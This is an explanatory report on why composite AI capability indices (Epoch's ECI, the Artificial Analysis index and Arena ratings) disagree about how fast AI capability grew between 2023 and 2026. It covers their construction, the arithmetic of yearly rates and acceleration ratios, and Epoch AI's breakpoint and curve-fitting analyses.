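# Why composite AI indices disagree about how fast capability is growing

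## How the indices are built and what a yearly rate means

A composite index of AI capability combines many test results or human votes into one score for each AI model. Researchers, companies and journalists follow the best score over time to judge how fast AI is improving. The indices sometimes disagree. Over the same months, the best score on one index may rise faster than before while the best score on another levels off.

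Most composite indices start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking rule. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, points out that a benchmark can't separate a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%, or a good model from a far better one when both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between these extremes, so one benchmark rarely shows a trend over several years. Composite indices are meant to get around this problem, and there are three main ways to build one.

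### Stitched indices

A stitched index estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, so that models which took different tests end up on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which resembles item response theory, the statistical technique that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Its core is one equation for the score of a model on a test:

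score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's steepness. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Steepness determines how fast the score changes around that halfway point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a steepness of 0.08. It has to gain only about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steepness of 0.21.

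To illustrate the stitching, suppose that model A took an easy test and a medium one, and that model B, which came out later, took the same medium test and a hard one. Suppose also that α is 0.1 for all three tests.

| | Easy test | Middling test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 73% | 27% |

If the middling test is assigned a difficulty of 140, A's score of 27% means that α(C − D) is about −1, which puts A's ability 10 points below the test, at 130. B's 73% puts B 10 points above it, at 150. A scored 73% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is 120, and by the same reasoning the hard test's is 160. The equation then predicts the scores missing from the table, about 5% for A on the hard test and about 95% for B on the easy one. Without the middling test, A and the easy test could move up or down the scale together without contradicting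 any score in the table.

The example assumes a value for the steepness, α. If α had been 0.2 for the middling test, the same two scores would have put A and B only 10 points apart, and four scores are not enough to determine which value is right. In practice, the steepness has to be estimated from the scores of the many other models that took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. That is about a fifth of all possible pairings, so the method depends heavily on different models having taken the same benchmarks. They dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting each benchmark to a common range, because results near the ends carry little information. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

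Epoch AI fits its index using only benchmark scores, without release dates, computing power or developer names, so if the index speeds up in some year, that does not come from an assumption about time. It fits all the scores together, so each new batch of results can slightly change an old model's score, even when nobody has tested that model again.

The equation doesn't fix a zero point or a unit, so whoever builds the index has to choose them. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because only the difference C − D enters the equation. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) at 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. For the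 ECI, Epoch AI first fits the model on a raw scale and then rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two anchors therefore have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. One ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between the anchors. Epoch AI writes in its *FAQ* that it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

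### Commercial averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index needs much less machinery. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs a chosen set of tests on each model and takes a weighted mean of the results:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score in per cent, each w is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%. Within coding, FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, has 10%.

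A model that scores 30% in knowledge work, 60% in coding, 40% in science and 50% in general has an index value of 45. If its successor scores 20 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench and the same on everything else, the index rises by 2. The same improvement on AutomationBench-AA, an office-automation test with a weight of 5%, would raise it by 1.

The company decides how much each test matters by choosing its weight, whereas a stitched index infers each test's difficulty and steepness from the results. The average also treats every percentage point on a test alike. A climb from 5% to 25% adds as much as a climb from 50% to 70%, though under the logistic equation the first is about twice as large a gain in ability. And since no test score can exceed 100%, neither can the index. As models approach the top of a test, they have less left to gain on it, until the company replaces the test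 and issues a new version of the index whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, gives models long business projects and produces a rating instead of a percentage. The rating combines pass-or-fail checks with comparisons between different models' work, mostly with other AI models as judges. To include it in the average, the company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A rating of 1,000 therefore counts as 25%, and a rating of 1,500 as 50%. The company freezes the converted rating when it adds a model, so that later additions do not change earlier models' scores.

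### Arena ratings

Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed test. A visitor types in any request, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024.

To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It assigns each model one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one model wins:

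P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. If the ratings are equal, each model wins half the votes. The higher-rated model wins 53% of the votes with a gap of 24 points, 64% with a gap of 100, and 76% with a gap of 200. Arena's software searches for the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable.

The gaps add up, so Arena can rank models that were never compared directly. If A wins 64% of its contests with B, and B wins 64% of its contests with C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should win about 76% of their contests. Model B has the same role as the middling test in the invented table. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same shape as the equation of a stitched index, except that an opponent replaces the test and every contest has the same steepness. A 200-point gap also means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top, a property called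 "additive invariance" on a University at Buffalo page about chess ratings.

The zero point is as arbitrary here as in the ECI. Chiang and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score changes none of the predicted win rates, and they simply fix the first model at 0. For display, Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000, to bring them into the range familiar from chess, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". (The 400 in the formula above matches this when one counts the fitted numbers in powers of ten.)

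The site first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits people, who improve or decline. The site later replaced it because, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, a released model mostly stays the same and the full record of votes is available, so the order of the votes should not matter. Under the rules in the same post, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, and it offers an extension of the rating model that accounts for the style of the answers. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

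Arena also keeps changing its procedure. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes corrections for two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

### From scores to rates

The frontier score at a given date is the best score of any model released by then. It can only stay level or rise, unless old scores are revised. Suppose the frontier on some index is 100 at the start of 2024, 110 at the start of 2025 and 128 in the middle of 2026. A model that scores 107 in March 2025 does not change the frontier, even if that score is impressive for the model's price or size.

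The yearly rate is the gain in the frontier score divided by the length of the period in years. In the first period, the frontier score rises 10 points in one year, a rate of 10 points per year. In the second, it rises 18 points in a year and a half, a rate of 12 points per year. The acceleration ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one, here 12/10 = 1.2. Growth is speeding up if the ratio is above 1 and slowing down if it is below 1.

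Rates over short periods are nearly useless. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 31 March 2025, an ECI of 144.6, and o3, released on 16 April, an ECI of 147.1. That works out to about 55 points a year, nearly three times the distance between the two anchor models. But the 90% intervals of the two scores overlap, and the sixteen-day gap mostly depends on when the companies happened to release their models.

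A more careful method is to fit lines through the whole series of record-setting models, so that the result does not depend on just two endpoints. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines, estimated from the data when the slope changed, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio above a set threshold as an acceleration. When they ran the procedure on simulated data in which ability had grown at a constant pace, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise in the scores and the length of the record. A ratio somewhat above 1, from one index and a short record, is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

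Yearly rates from different indices cannot be compared directly because each index defines a point differently. A gain of 30 points a year on one index does not mean faster progress than a gain of 10 on another. Ten ECI points are half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Ten points on the Artificial Analysis index are ten percentage points on a weighted average of nine tests. On Arena, a ten-point lead over another model corresponds to a 51.4% win rate against it.

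The acceleration ratio avoids this problem, at least partly. Suppose the publisher of the invented index doubles every score and adds 1,000. The frontier goes from 1,200 to 1,220 to 1,256, and the yearly rates become 20 and 24. Their ratio is still 1.2. In general, if every score x becomes a + bx, with b positive, subtracting one score from another removes a, and dividing one rate by the other removes b. Epoch AI likewise says that the ECI's slope in points per year has no meaning by itself, but that a change in the slope does. Percentage growth, however, depends on the scale. The first year's gain is 10% on the original scale and 1.7% on the new one, with the same models and the same results.

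This protection covers only shifts and stretches of the scale, and a nonlinear conversion from one scale to another can change the ratio. The scores within each index must also be comparable over the whole period, and they may not be if a commercial average releases a new version. Finally, the two periods must be the same for every index, because moving the dividing date a few months later can put a large release in the earlier period instead of the later one.

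## What each index says about the same periods

Three periods cover most of the time since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The first runs from GPT-4 to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second runs from the full o1, in December 2024, to GPT-5 in August 2025. The third runs from GPT-5 to July 2026, or to November 2026 where an index has scores that recent.

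Only the ECI has scores for all three periods. Epoch AI published the data behind the 1 September 2026 edition, which contains every model needed up to July 2026, so the rates can all come from one fit. Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026 also rates models from 2023 and 2026 together, but Arena (2026) shows only a rank for most of the older models, so it can't be used for the same three periods. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed version too often to cover any of the periods. The Substack author datamager works around this by collecting Artificial Analysis's test results from several versions and joining them with item response theory. The resulting stitched index covers the second and third periods.

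The table gives the best model and its score at both ends of each period. Every gain, yearly rate and ratio is calculated from the published scores. Each ratio compares a row's yearly rate with the rate in the row above.

| Index | Period | Start | End | Gain (arithmetic) | Points per year (arithmetic) | Acceleration ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 edition | Mar 2023 to Sept 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 10.4 | 7.0 | – |
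| | Dec 2024 to Aug 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| | Aug 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| ECI, November 2026 edition (whole numbers) | Mar 2023 to Sept 2024 | GPT-4, 122 | o1-mini, 135 | 13 | 8.7 | – |
| | Dec 2024 to Aug 2025 | o1, 141 | GPT-5, 150 | 9 | 14 | 1.6 |
| | Aug 2025 to Nov 2026 | GPT-5, 150 | best score, 173 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 |
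| Restitched Artificial Analysis data | Dec 2024 to Aug 2025 | o1, 1,200 | GPT-5, 1,571 | 371 | 581 | – |
| | Aug 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5, 1,571 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,900 | 329 | 357 | 0.6 |
| Arena, snapshot of 22 November 2026 | Mar 2023 to Feb 2026 | GPT-4, at most 1,305 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | at least 198 | at least 68 | – |
| | Feb to Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 24 | 30 | at most 0.44 |
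| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | Jan to May 2026 | best score, 50 | best score, 61 | 11 | 27 to 45 | – |

The periods labelled "to July 2026" end on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring model in datamager's index. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead a month earlier and still held it.

Since August 2025, growth has sped up slightly on the ECI and slowed on the restitched data. On Arena, growth has been much slower in 2026 than in the previous three years. Some of these ratios are much more reliable than others.

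### How firm the ECI ratios are

A frontier score rises in steps, so the rate between two dates depends on whether the dates fall just before or just after a step. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In the September edition, o1 raised the frontier by 6.0 points in a single day, about a sixth of the climb from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. None of the three periods contains that step, because the first ends in September 2024 and the second begins when o1 was already out.

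Moving the dates by even a day therefore greatly changes the ratio between the second and third periods. The next table uses only the September 2026 edition, and all its rates and ratios come from arithmetic.

| Choice of dates | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 11.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| Start one day before o1 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 0.65 |
| Start with o1-mini in September 2024 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 0.9 |
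| Divide one day before GPT-5 | 7.6 | 16.2 | 2.1 |
| End with the release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| End on 1 September 2026 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 1.0 |

Some of these choices are worse than others. Starting a day before o1 counts o1's jump as growth over the following eight months, and dividing a day before GPT-5 counts GPT-5's jump in the later period. The fairest simple rule is probably to count from one record to the next, which gives a ratio of 1.3. But by 1 September Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks, and including those weeks lowers the ratio to 1.0. Epoch AI's fitted line through all the record-setting reasoning models rises at a constant 14 points a year from September 2024.

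The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. The least and most favourable combinations of these endpoints give ratios of 0.7 and 1.7. A proper 90% interval for the ratio would be narrower, since both scores are unlikely to be so far off at once. If the frontier had kept up its pace from the second period, it would have reached 160.6 in July 2026, which is well inside the interval for Claude Fable 5. The September edition makes a marked slowdown after GPT-5 look unlikely, but it doesn't show that growth sped up.

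Refitting the index also changes the ratio. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's model pages listed *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* at 122, *o1-mini* at 135, *o1* at 141 and *GPT-5* at 150. GPT-5's score is fixed as an anchor, so the drop of almost 2 points in o1's score widens the gap between them and raises the rate for the second period from 11.5 to 14. With September's score for Claude Fable 5, the ratio would then be 0.96. That figure mixes two editions and is not an estimate, but it shows how sensitive the ratio is to a change of a point or two in o1's score.

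In the November edition, the ratio is 1.3, over a longer third period. The same model pages give a best score of 173, more than 10 points above the September frontier. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a web page that charts the same index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the record holder, with a score of 174. The yearly rate of 18 assumes a mid-November end date. Much of it comes from the last few months, and data ending in the summer would show steady growth.

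The ratio between the first two periods is 1.6 in both editions, even though GPT-4's score fell by 4 points from one to the other. The choice of dates affects the ratio more. On 11 September 2024, the day before o1-mini came out, the best score was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, and the frontier had gained only 2.5 points a year since GPT-4. Ending the first period there would raise the ratio to about 4.5. If the first period runs until o1's release in December, which closes the gap between the periods, its rate is 9.3 points a year and the ratio falls to 1.2. All three versions show an acceleration, but its size varies so much that the figure of 1.6 means little by itself. The interval for GPT-4's score, from 120.8 to 130.1, is also wider than the whole gain from o1 to GPT-5.

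### Arena

The Arena snapshot has the advantage that one fit covers every model on it, from GPT-4 to the leaders of November 2026. But the page shows ratings for only a few of the 427 models, mainly the top fifteen and the ten with the best quality for their cost. GPT-4 is in neither group, but its rating can be no higher than 1,305, the rating of Granite 4.1 8B, a small model among the ten cost leaders. GPT-4 ranks 307th, and Granite 4.1 8B must rank 294th or better because it is not on Arena's separate list of models without cost data, which includes every rank from 295 down.

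The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, is at least 222 points above GPT-4, which corresponds to winning at least 78% of votes against it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a rating of 1,503 in the same fit, the highest of any model released by that date. The top rating rose by at least 68 points a year up to then and by about 30 points a year afterwards. To match the earlier pace, the best model in November would have needed a rating of about 1,557.

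This ratio has a different weakness from the ECI's. It compares almost three years with nine and a half months, and the gain within those months is very uneven. Claude Fable 5, which led the ECI in June, has an Arena rating of 1,504, one point above Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the 24-point gain came after the summer, mostly from Google's Gemini 4 series. Measured in July, Arena's growth in 2026 would have been close to zero.

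Over the same months, from 5 February to 9 July 2026, the ECI frontier rose from 156.2 to 162.5. On a benchmark where the February leader scored 50%, a model that much higher on ECI would score about 62% if the benchmark is as steep as WeirdML, or 79% if it is as steep as ARC-AGI. A one-point lead on Arena means winning 50.1% of the votes. The two indices clearly disagree about the first half of 2026, whatever the reason for the small gains on Arena. The disagreement does not depend on where the second period ended or how Epoch AI revised o1.

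Arena also has different leaders on the dates in the main table. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, ranks 113th in the snapshot, below GPT-4.5 (96th), which OpenAI released about five months earlier and which scores 12 points lower than GPT-5 on the ECI. Among the models with a printed rank that were out by 7 August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode ranks highest, at 86th. So even if Arena printed ratings for o1 and GPT-5, the difference between them would not measure how fast the frontier advanced in 2025.

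### The Artificial Analysis index

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index lasted less than half a year. Its best score rose from 50 in January 2026 to 61 in May, a rate of 27 to 45 points a year, depending on the exact dates. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9, apparently still on version 4.0. Using that score as the end point gives a rate of 34 to 42 points a year. Version 4.0 has no earlier period to compare with either rate, so we can't calculate an acceleration ratio.

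A week later, on 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, which replaced old tests with three harder ones, reduced the total number of tests by one and changed the weights. Its ranking of 17 July put the same Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Joining the scores from the two versions would make it look as if the best AI model had become worse. datamager notes the same apparent decline over a longer period, from a best score of 69 in August 2025 to 61 in the summer of 2026. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis announced on 27 October, is too recent for a yearly rate. Globaia switched its chart from this index to the ECI in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had run only the newest models through version 5.

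Artificial Analysis has started to address the problem itself with a Progress Index, on its *AI Trends* page, which estimates general capability by applying item response theory to results from the company's tests. The scores behind the index would be the obvious check on datamager's figures, since both use the same tests. So far the company has published only charts, without a table of values, so the comparison doesn't include the index.

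### The ECI against the restitched data

The clearest conflict in the main table is between two stitched indices, the ECI and the restitched data, which both have scores for o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From the second period to the third, the yearly rate rises from about 11 to about 14 points on the ECI but falls from about 580 to about 360 on the restitched data.

The arithmetic is correct. GPT-5 came out 233 days after o1, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out 336 days after GPT-5. A gain of 371 points in 233 days is 581 points a year, and a gain of 329 in 336 days is 357 a year, or 0.61 times the earlier rate. datamager's own projections indirectly confirm the end date. They start from 1,900 points and use two recent rates, 519 and 302 points a year, to reach 2,667 and 2,346 by the end of 2027, which in both cases implies a start around 9 July 2026. The post doesn't give dates for the periods behind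 those two rates, so they can't be used to check the 581 and the 357.

Part of the contrast arises because the two ratios use different final models. The ECI ratio of 1.2 uses Claude Fable 5, and the restitched ratio of 0.61 uses GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ECI ratio also uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an ECI of 161.1, the ECI's later rate is 12.0 points a year and its ratio is 1.05. For the same three models on the same three dates, then, the ECI shows roughly steady growth rather than a speed-up, while the restitched ratio still shows a slowdown.

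The two indices disagree about growth because they place GPT-5 differently between o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 came out 41% of the way through the time between those two releases. On the ECI, its score is 40% of the way from o1's to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the three models lie almost exactly on a straight line. In the restitched index, its score of 1,571 is 53% of the way, so the yearly rate of growth falls by almost 40% after GPT-5. That index would also show steady growth if GPT-5 had scored 1,487, which is 84 points lower on a scale where o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are 700 points apart.

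Noise in repeated tests is unlikely to account for the 84 points on its own. datamager gives no margins of error, but it reports that frozen models came within 1% of their old scores when measured again on a new set of tests. If that were the only source of error, and o1 stayed at 1,200 as the fixed origin of the scale, the ratio would lie between 0.53 and 0.71. For the ECI, the extreme ends of Epoch AI's intervals for o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol give a range of 0.67 to 1.6, which barely overlaps with datamager's.

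Other errors in the restitched index could be larger, and outsiders can't estimate them yet. datamager hasn't released the code, and the older results come from Internet Archive copies of the leaderboard. The method also freezes a model's score once it is set, so a mistake in GPT-5's score would stay in the index, whereas Epoch AI's joint refitting could correct it. At the time of the post, only two of the tests in use had a difficulty above the best models' scores, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score rests on very little evidence. If that score is too low, growth since GPT-5 has been faster than 357 points a year, but the true score would have to be about 2,100 for there to be no slowdown.

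The ECI deserves more weight because it draws on many more benchmarks and its intervals are public. But the restitched index differs from it in more than one period. According to the post, the restitched index's frontier gained nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years, so it must have started near zero in early 2023. That leaves about 1,200 points for the time up to o1, or roughly 610 to 680 points a year depending on the starting month. The yearly rate would then have fallen from above 600 to 581 and then to 357, whereas growth on the ECI accelerated between the first two periods.

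The two indices also rank some models differently. In datamager's index, the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) caught up with GPT-5 in January 2026. On the ECI, no open-weight model had reached GPT-5's score of 150 by the end of that month. The closest was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 148.2 with an interval that ends at 149.4. Stretching or bending a scale changes the distances between models but not their order, so a difference in scale cannot fully explain the disagreement. An overly high score for GPT-5 in datamager's index would not explain it either, because open-weight models would then have taken longer to catch up than on the ECI, and they took less time.

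## The case that growth sped up in 2024 and then held steady

Epoch AI has argued in several analyses that AI progress sped up in 2024. In its account, the frontier score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until that spring and by about 15 points a year afterwards. In its September 2026 data, the score rose at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each used its own.

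### Two lines that meet in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates at which the lines could meet and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The fitted scores rise by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration ratio of 1.85.

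Two joined lines always fit at least as closely as one, so a closer fit alone is little evidence of a break. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise every extra parameter and are better when lower. The AIC falls from 48.8 for the single line to 43.6 for the joined lines, and the BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of a break. But with only 17 data points, the AIC needs a small-sample correction, which reduces the AIC ratio to about 4.

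Epoch AI also resampled the data at random many times and repeated the fit. The joined lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%. In the middle 90% of the results, the earlier rate was between 6 and 11 points a year, the later rate was between 13 and 18, and the ratio was between 1.3 and 3.1. The break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up therefore has decent support, but its size and date are uncertain.

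### How soon a doubling of pace would show

Ho and colleagues fitted joined lines in almost the same way, on the raw scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year after it. Since the gap of 0.84 units between those two models equals 20 ECI points, the slopes correspond to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for an acceleration. When they added results from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

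They designed the rule mainly to detect future accelerations, such as one that might occur if AI systems began to automate AI research. To find out how soon they could detect one, they tested the rule on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In a typical trial, ability and benchmark difficulty rose together from 2020, and in 2027 ability began growing twice as fast while difficulty kept its old pace. Each simulated model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores and looked for a break in the trend.

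When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. The size of the speed-up made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

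The method detects a doubling quickly, but its false positive rate is 38%. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 50% should then raise it to about 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

### Four measures and eight curves

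The breakpoint analysis compared only a straight line and a line with one bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves, using four measures of ability.

The first measure is the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 by adding a result for GPT-3.5. The second is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of this length, so that a constant doubling time becomes a straight line.

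Epoch AI built the other two measures itself, by applying item response theory to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. One covers mathematics, with questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME competition and the website MathArena. The other covers only WeirdML V2, the second version of the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Guessing earns points on some of those tasks, and some have a ceiling below 100%, so Epoch AI first rescales each score so that the guessing score becomes 0% and the ceiling becomes 100%. If guessing earns 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

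The table lists the curves from slowest growth to fastest. y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | one line for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models | a jump, a change of pace, or both |
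| Joined lines | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | steadily rising pace |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rising pace |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | pace that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite score at a finite date |

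A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which means fitting each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measuring its errors on later data, then adding one observation and repeating. The first forecasts start from June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the error over the six months after each cutoff as its main criterion.

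Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One version contains only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into a daily series, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line to the next record. The straight lines keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. To test how robust the top ranking was, Epoch AI left out single observations or blocks of days and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

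Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics had sped up since 2023. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models their own trend, predicted best across all three. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each measure, several curves in which the pace keeps rising predicted nearly as well. The study therefore supports a speedup more strongly than it supports a single speedup followed by a steady pace.

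The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Cross-validation fits the curve without the later scores, but the researchers who included this curve already knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

On WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best, so there was no sign of an acceleration. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any break would be hard to detect. A result from such a short record can't refute the other three, but it is a reason not to assume the speed-up is universal.

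Epoch AI similarly warns that the three positive results rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, where computers can check answers, and progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

### The time horizon as a cross-check

Ho and colleagues did not include METR's tasks among the benchmarks they combined, so METR's time horizon gives the case some support from outside the ECI. Epoch AI looked for a break in the time horizon's trend and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4 in 2024, a 75% speed-up.

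They also found that the two scales are closely related. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is a model's ability on their raw scale. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Under it, a slope of 0.352 units a year means that the time horizon doubles every 6.4 months, and a slope of 0.689 means every 3.3 months. Both figures are close to METR's own.

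The date of the change is less clear. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes repeated fits to resampled METR data. The median date of the break is in late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fall before the middle of May, months before the first reasoning models and before the October date that Epoch AI found. Reasoning models also don't always have longer time horizons in METR's results. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, a reasoning model.

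A more basic doubt about the cross-check is that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement error, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. People build tests in response to what current models can and can't do. If new tests in 2024 happened to favour the skills that new models were gaining, both measures would show a speed-up even if general ability had grown at the same pace as before.

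Ho and colleagues also tested whether companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated ability once from benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score and once from the rest. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, or about two months of progress at the pace since 2024, but dividing the benchmarks at random could easily have produced a gap of that size. This is mildly reassuring about tuning, but it doesn't show whether the tests as a whole drifted towards the new models' strengths. Agreement with METR makes it less likely that the speed-up is an artifact of how the benchmarks were stitched together, but it does much less to rule out a bias common to both sets of tests.

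### How the earlier rate depends on the start

The start date of the data barely affects the later rate of about 15 points a year, but it does affect the earlier rate. In the data behind the breakpoint analysis, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scores 127.3. That is a gain of 1.5 points in almost thirteen months, or 1.4 points a year, far below Epoch AI's 8.3.

The next table shows how the joined lines change when the oldest models are excluded. All its figures come from refitting Epoch AI's 17 record-setting scores with the break fixed at 8 April 2024. The first row reproduces Epoch AI's own result.

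| First model in the data | Points per year before the break | Points per year after the break | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
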